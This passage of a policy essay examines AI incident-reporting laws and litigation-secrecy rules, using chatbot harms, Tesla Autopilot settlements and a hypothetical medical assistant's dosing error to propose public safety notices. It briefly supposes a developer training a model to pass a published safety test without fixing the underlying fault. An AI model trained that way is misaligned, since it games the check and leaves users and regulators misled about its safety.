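SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report of a case like that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot. One death is far below the law's threshold for catastrophe, and a chatbot that responds badly to a user is not out of control in the sense the law seems to intend. New York's law uses the same definition. Starting in July 2027, a separate California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Other developers could learn from those figures how often the problem arises, but not what happened in any one conversation.

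In Europe the answer would depend on the company. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply even after 2027. Article 55 could apply to OpenAI, because a serious incident includes a death to which an AI system "indirectly" led. But OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, and a company that takes this view may decide it has nothing to report. NHTSA's crash reporting order avoids this problem for cars by making companies report a claim even if they think it is false. Article 55 might not apply to a smaller chatbot company if its model isn't powerful enough. Even if a company did file a report, other developers would not see it unless someone chose to release it.

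A death in a car with driver assistance on would not have to be reported under any of these AI laws. Driving software is not a general-purpose frontier model, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 don't apply. The AI Act leaves cars mostly to Europe's separate rules for approving vehicles, so Article 73 doesn't cover them either. In the United States, the carmaker would have to report the death to NHTSA, and other developers could read the parts of the report that the company had not blacked out.

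Doyle's overdose would probably fall outside these laws as well. The American laws do not cover Calder, because it builds its assistant on a model and doesn't train a frontier model itself. If European regulators treated the assistant as a medical device, Article 73 might apply from August 2028. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, according to a comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues. This matters for a fault like Calder's, which might never kill fifty people at once but could injure one person a week for years.

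### The case for keeping reports confidential

SB 53 exempts companies' reports from public records requests because a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet repaired. If the Hugging Face attack had relied on a flaw that other companies shared, publishing the details immediately would have helped criminals exploit it. Cal OES or the state attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. Even legislators may get a redacted copy, according to CalMatters (2025).

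Confidentiality may also lead companies to report more candidly to officials. A company that expects plaintiffs' lawyers to read its report has a reason to write as little as possible, or to decide that the incident falls just below the reporting threshold. To reduce this fear, the EU's code states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing." OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, whether or not it had to, which fits the idea that companies will report more when reporting is less risky for them. But it had already faced public attention over that attack, and it kept quiet about RubyGems under the same rules, so confidentiality was evidently not enough to make it report everything.

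Defenders of confidential reports can also argue that a report serves its purpose once it reaches someone with the power to act. Bommasani and colleagues expect that existing regulators could address many of the problems these reports reveal, without new powers over AI. The argument is stronger for car crashes, where NHTSA can order a recall, than for AI models. Cal OES mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. It can pass a report on, but it cannot make a developer fix its model, and no one has to warn the developer's rivals.

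Most of these reasons justify a delay or some redactions, but they are weaker grounds for keeping the whole account secret after the company has fixed the fault. Aviation's confidential reporting system publishes what happened without the pilot's name. California will also omit names, but it will combine the incidents into a yearly summary, which could remove details that other developers need. If the first summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether frontier models caused no serious harm or caused harm that the law doesn't cover.

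## Rules that would release the safety facts and still let parties settle

If no reporting law covers Ruth Doyle's overdose, her lawsuit may be the only way anyone learns why Calder's assistant doubled her dose. Legislators, regulators and judges have tried several ways to release such facts from lawsuits while still letting the parties settle. They designed most of these methods for tires, medical devices or household goods, using definitions that fit poorly with software that changes every week.

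### Laws against hiding hazards

Florida passed the first state law of this type in 1990. Its Sunshine in Litigation Act, reprinted in the Florida Senate's *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters* (2024), forbids judges to enter orders that conceal a "public hazard". The Act defines this as any device, person, procedure or product that "has caused and is likely to cause injury." It also voids any part of a contract that conceals such a hazard. If a company wants to keep a document secret, the judge reads it in private and releases only the parts that would help the public. The Act protects trade secrets only if they have nothing to do with the hazard. Anyone substantially affected, including a reporter, may challenge an order or agreement.

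There is little evidence of what the law has achieved. In *Sunshine in litigation*, Shaw was surprised that courts had so seldom interpreted it and wondered whether lawyers knew about it. Two of the AI settlements concern the deaths of Jeremy Banner and Sewell Setzer in Florida. The Act may allow both families to talk about the hazard whatever they signed, but they would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. A reporter would have trouble challenging an agreement that nobody outside the case has read.

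The definition of a hazard is also a problem. The defense law firm RumbergerKirk says in *Florida Sunshine Litigation Act Public Hazard Definition Could be Hazard for Defense* that it can seem too vague. Florida's courts have narrowed it a little. An appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Gross, that a practice that costs people only money is not a public hazard. Meisen-Vehrs reads the cases as requiring something tangible, such as a defective tire, and a chatbot company could argue that its software isn't tangible. The words "likely to cause injury" create a bigger gap. If Calder repairs its shortening step before it settles, it can argue that its product is no longer likely to hurt anyone, and its rival's users get no warning.

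Texas adopted a court rule, Rule 76a, the same year. It presumes that the public may see settlement agreements, even unfiled ones, and discovery documents about matters that probably endanger public health or safety. The settlement amount can stay secret. Unlike Florida, Texas requires public notice and a hearing, which is fairer to a company that denies there is a hazard. But the rule doesn't define a danger to public health or safety, and according to Meisen-Vehrs, the courts have made an exception for some unfiled discovery.

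In 2022 California considered a more detailed law, SB 1149, which passed the state Senate 26 to 10 but never became law. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1149* (2022) explains that it would have voided settlement terms that hid the facts about a dangerous product, and stopped judges and arbitrators from approving secrecy just because both sides wanted it. A company could still have asked for an order protecting a trade secret, but it would have had to identify the secret and show that its interest clearly outweighed the public's. Lawyers who advised clients to sign a banned term could have faced discipline.

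More than two dozen business groups opposed the bill. They warned that a company could sue a competitor just to obtain its secrets, and that fewer cases would settle. The committee expected judges to dismiss such suits early. It accepted that a company might fight the first case over a product much harder, but thought later cases would settle faster because the evidence would already be public. This is plausible for a product like the birth control implant Essure, over which more than 27,000 people sued in California. It is worse for Doyle, who would go through the longer fight so that people who sue after her could settle faster.

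Congress has never passed any version of the federal Sunshine in Litigation Act, which would have made judges look for hazards in documents that the two sides had not yet exchanged.

Evidence that sunshine rules don't discourage settlement is also limited. Meisen-Vehrs notes that after the federal court in South Carolina restricted sealed settlements, its judges tried two fewer cases in the next twelve months than in the previous twelve. But that rule covers only settlements that parties file with the court, and most parties never file theirs.

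### Keeping only the amount and the name secret

SB 1149 would have let the parties hide the settlement amount and the injured person's identity and medical details. Even Zitrin (2004), in *The Judicial Function*, accepts secrecy about amounts and the names of innocent people.

Zitrin describes Kim Van Etten, whose son Danny died when a Firestone tire came apart. Her lawyer told her that a public case would take years, so she signed a settlement that kept secret both the amount and the documents produced in discovery. Other people died in similar crashes. "I felt like I killed those people," she told CBS in 2000. Under a rule that allowed secrecy for the amount but not for the safety facts, she could have given the documents to a reporter, but Firestone might have paid her less. Harassment cases in Los Angeles continued to settle under a similar rule, though perhaps for smaller amounts.

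Small differences in wording can defeat such a rule. Stanford Law School calls harassment laws like New York's "phantom reforms" because they allow confidentiality if the victim prefers it, and companies can pressure victims to state that preference. In the states with stricter laws, a victim can sue and recover legal fees if the company tries to enforce a banned term. Without that protection, Doyle might have to pay a lawyer to defend her right to speak.

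The rule's main weakness is that Doyle could describe her overdose but not its cause, unless the rule also covered information from discovery, as SB 1149 would have.

### Reporting settlements to a regulator

A law can also leave the settlement secret but make the company report it to a regulator. Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act has done this for consumer products since 1990. A manufacturer must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it settles or loses three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries involving one "particular model" within a two-year period. A new period starts on January 1 of every odd-numbered year, and the company has 30 days to report after the third settlement or judgment.

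The short report names the manufacturer and the model, gives the type of injury, and states whether each case ended in a settlement or a judgment. The company never has to give the amount, and it has to identify the lawsuit only if it lost. It may also deny that its product hurt anyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *16 C.F.R. Part 1116* (1992) calls this duty a "safety net." Companies must separately report products that create an unreasonable risk of serious injury, but that requires them to judge their own products, while section 37 only requires them to count cases.

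Consumer Reports investigated the law in 2021 and found that the CPSC rarely learns of these lawsuits, according to KSAT's *How early warnings about dangerous products may be missed* (2021). FOX6's *Product safety warning system concerns* (2021) reports that the agency had cited only two companies in 25 years for failing to report them. The original bill would have required a report as soon as anyone filed a single suit. Jonathan Judge, a lawyer who advises manufacturers, told Consumer Reports that the law is fine as it is. But Judge (2021), in *Consumer Product Manufacturers*, points out that the count returns to zero every two years. A company with two settlements when a two-year period ends in December can therefore avoid a report by finishing the third in January.

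Section 37 doesn't cover claims that a company settles before anyone sues, and it doesn't mention arbitration. It also doesn't help other manufacturers, because agency staff may not publish the required contents of a report (Consumer Product Safety Commission [CPSC], 2013). A separate provision makes it hard for the CPSC to name a dangerous product if the manufacturer objects. Public Citizen gives the example of the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies. The agency issued a vague warning about inclined sleepers, and the public learned of the deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play only because staff accidentally sent unredacted data to Consumer Reports.

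Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after the Firestone tire failures. NHTSA estimated that a recall two years earlier might have saved 143 of the 192 people who died, according to Warranty Week (2003). The act requires large vehicle manufacturers to send NHTSA details of claims alleging a death or injury, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage. The claim triggers the report, so a later settlement can't prevent it. NHTSA automatically keeps the warranty and complaint data confidential, but a company must request confidentiality for a death or injury report.

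This system depends on companies to count honestly, which Honda did not do. It failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries between 2003 and 2014, eight of them involving ruptured Takata air bags, according to *Honda will pay 70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths* (Nawaguna, 2015). It reported only 1,114 in the same period, according to *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million* (Americus Times-Recorder), so NHTSA received fewer than half of the reports Honda should have made over those eleven years.

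Medicine also requires hospitals to read the reports. Since 1990, insurers and hospitals have had to tell the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, when they pay a malpractice claim for a doctor, even if the patient never sued. They must give the amount and describe the alleged mistake. The public can't look up a doctor, but a hospital must check the database before it lets a doctor practice there and every two years afterward. The best-known loophole is that the rule covers only payments made for a named practitioner. If the patient's lawyer drops the doctor from the claim and the hospital pays in its own name, nobody has to report the doctor.

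### Counting Tesla's settlements

Section 37 doesn't cover cars, but Tesla's settlements show how a similar trigger would work for AI. Only Walter Huang's case, which settled in April 2024, falls in the 2023–24 period, and the other six fall in 2025–26. Each case involved one crash, which counts once no matter how many people it killed.

| What counts as one model | Settlements in 2025–26 | When the third one came |
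|---|---|---|
| The car | Model 3: Banner, Maldonado. Model S: Gardena, Mendoza. Model Y: Tran, Story | Not by early December 2026 |
| Autopilot in any car | Banner, Maldonado, Gardena, Tran, Mendoza | September 2025 at the earliest, and by the end of that year |
| Autopilot and Full Self-Driving together | The same five, and Story | The same |
| The software version | Unknown, but the crashes happened between 2019 and 2023 | Probably never |

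The date for Autopilot depends on when in 2025 the Banner family settled and whether James Tran's injuries were serious enough to count, and neither is clear.

Section 37 also counts judgments for plaintiffs, even while the company appeals. The car in the Key Largo crash was a Model S, so including that case would bring the Model S count to three in September 2026, when the Mendoza family settled. But under the CPSC's rules, a settlement becomes final only when the court dismisses the case against the manufacturer. If the judge dismissed the Mendoza case against Tesla in January 2027, the count for 2025–26 would stay at two and Tesla would not have to report on the Model S.

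Tesla would initially decide what counts as a model, because the CPSC leaves that to the manufacturer, within reason. It could define the model as the car, arguing that the same software may perform differently in vehicles of different sizes. The regulator could reply that the suits all concern Autopilot, and point to the CPSC's rule that component makers must count suits over a component even when it was in different products.

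Counting each software version as a separate model is the most worrying choice. Under the statute, a product is a separate model if it has any distinctive characteristic that could affect its safety. An update that changes when a car brakes would seem to qualify, and so would one that changes how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager. A company that updates its software every week could claim a new model every week and never reach three settlements with any one of them.

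A legislature could prevent this by counting every claim against a named product, whatever version was running. It could also require a report after the first lawsuit, as the original version of section 37 would have. Under that rule, Tesla would have had to report Huang's case in 2019, about six years before the third Autopilot settlement.

Such a report would have added little for Tesla, because NHTSA has other ways to learn about fatal crashes. It would add more for chatbots, which no federal agency monitors in the same way. To cover settlements that a company reaches before a lawsuit, an AI law would have to count written demands for payment, as the malpractice database does, and include arbitration.

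### Letting plaintiffs share the evidence

Lance Cooper had to break a protective order to tell NHTSA about General Motors' ignition switch. One more sentence in the order, allowing the parties to give the agency safety information, could have made this unnecessary. In 2016 NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements in car cases always allow this. The recommendation isn't binding, and the San Francisco court's template order doesn't follow it.

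Courts have more experience with orders that let plaintiffs share documents with each other. In *Garcia v. Peeples* (1987), a suit over a General Motors car's fuel system, the Texas Supreme Court held that the plaintiff should be able to share what he received with lawyers in similar cases. It reasoned that companies answer more honestly when lawyers can compare the answers. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, said in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003) that it strongly favors giving plaintiffs in related cases access to discovery.

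Lawyers who receive documents under a sharing order usually promise to obey the same restrictions, which keeps the company's secrets from its competitors and the press. The next patient to sue Calder could start with the error reports instead of spending a year asking for them. Calder would also have less reason to pay Doyle for silence, since settling with her would no longer keep the documents from other patients' lawyers. The order has to let her lawyer keep copies after the case ends, or Calder could settle early and demand everything back.

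This is probably the easiest of these reforms to adopt, because a judge can do it without a new law. The main weakness is that Calder's rival still learns nothing. It also helps less if no regulator has both the power and the staff to act on the documents. For a chatbot, a state attorney general may be the best available recipient.

### Settlements that publish reforms

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he did not commit. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry store video to an old driver's license photo of him, and a security contractor who had seen only the video had picked him out of a photo lineup. Williams sued the city with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and a public list of reforms.

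Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a lineup that follows directly from one. They need other evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers in the technology's limits and to review cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

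Any police department can read the agreement and see the mistake. The software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who picks the same person may only be confirming the resemblance. The agreement doesn't show why the software selected Williams, but a department can change its procedure without knowing that.

Private companies will seldom agree to this voluntarily. Detroit is a public body whose settlement would have been hard to hide, and Williams wanted reform as well as money. Doyle could ask Calder to publish what it had fixed, but she would probably have to accept less money, and most of the benefit would go to strangers.

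### What another developer needs

Calder's rival needs an account of the failure that it can apply to its own product. It doesn't need Doyle's name or Calder's code. A regulator published such an account in 1941, over a company's objections. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets for Public Good* (Morten, 2022) describes how FDA inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by the Winthrop Chemical Company. Winthrop had put tablet machines for two drugs next to each other, which made it easy for workers to mix them up.

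Winthrop wanted to correct the problem quietly, but the FDA announced the details, which helped shape manufacturing rules for the whole industry. Another drugmaker could check whether its own machines stood too close together without learning anything about Winthrop's formulas.

AI failures can yield the same kind of lesson. The tests in the table are examples of what another developer or user could try.

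| Failure | Type of hazard | Safeguard that failed | Test that might have caught it | Details tied to one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's assistant | It confuses similar drug names when it shortens long records | Nobody followed up two complaints | Ask about pairs of similar drugs, with full and shortened records | The code that shortens records |
| Uber's test vehicle | It loses track of a person's path when it reclassifies her | One inattentive employee was the only backup | Simulate a pedestrian crossing mid-block while the labels change | Source code and sensor settings |
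| ChatGPT, as OpenAI described it | Protections weaken as a conversation grows | Responses to users in distress | Send the same messages early and late in long conversations | Model weights and training data |
| Detroit's arrest of Williams | A lineup repeats the software's mistake | Human confirmation of the match | Put known wrong matches in lineups and count how often witnesses pick them | The matching algorithm |

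The test may be the most useful column for AI. Engineers can't always trace a bad answer to a cause inside a model, and a rival's model may behave the same way for a different reason, but the rival can still run the test. The test also reveals less about the original product than its code or weights would. A company could train its model to pass a published test without fixing the wider problem, so developers should vary the questions.

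A court or regulator could require the parties to file a one-page notice when they settle. The notice would give the hazard, the failed safeguard and the test, and leave out the settlement amount, the victim's name and any real conversation. By the eve of trial, the experts on both sides have often done most of the work needed to write it, but if the case settles before discovery, there may be little to include except the hazard. The company shouldn't write the notice alone, since it might leave out the worst part, as Cruise did in its first crash reports. The plaintiff's expert could add anything missing, and the notice could record a disagreement about the cause without resolving it.

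### What the rules would cost

Engineers may write less down if they expect the public to read it. But they already know that a plaintiff's lawyer may read their messages, so a notice that quotes nobody should make them only slightly more cautious about what they write. Lawmakers could reduce this effect further by keeping the notice out of evidence in damages suits, as they do with the findings of federal crash investigators, while preserving victims' right to the underlying documents. A greater danger is that companies will avoid learning things they would have to report, for example by not running a test or by settling before the experts finish.

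Misuse is a problem mainly when the test itself shows how to cause harm, as it might if a chatbot had helped someone make a poison. Morten suggests that regulators could share sensitive information with approved users for approved purposes, while keeping it from competitors. That would suit academic researchers who want to study chat logs, but not safety lessons, because competitors need to fix the same fault. A regulator could instead send a dangerous test privately to other developers and publish a general description after they have had time to respond.

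The burden on small firms depends heavily on how the rule is designed. A report like section 37's takes a few minutes if a company has kept track of its lawsuits. Arguing over each confidential document, as SB 1149 might have required, could cost a small company more than the claim. NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting* shows that the TREAD Act's rules require the smallest vehicle manufacturers to report claims about deaths but not injuries. An AI rule could make similar allowances, but a complete exemption would be risky because a company with ten employees can give medical advice to millions of people.

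Reports can also go unread. In 1998 a researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA about 21 failures of Firestone tires, but the agency didn't open an investigation until 2000. The TREAD Act then gave NHTSA far more data, but General Motors still didn't recall cars with the faulty ignition switch until 2014. When Congress created section 37, it required the CPSC to report how many settlements companies had disclosed and how many enforcement actions followed, but only in 1992 and 1993. An AI law could require those figures every year. It could also borrow from the malpractice database by requiring a hospital to check for settlement notices before licensing an assistant like Calder's.
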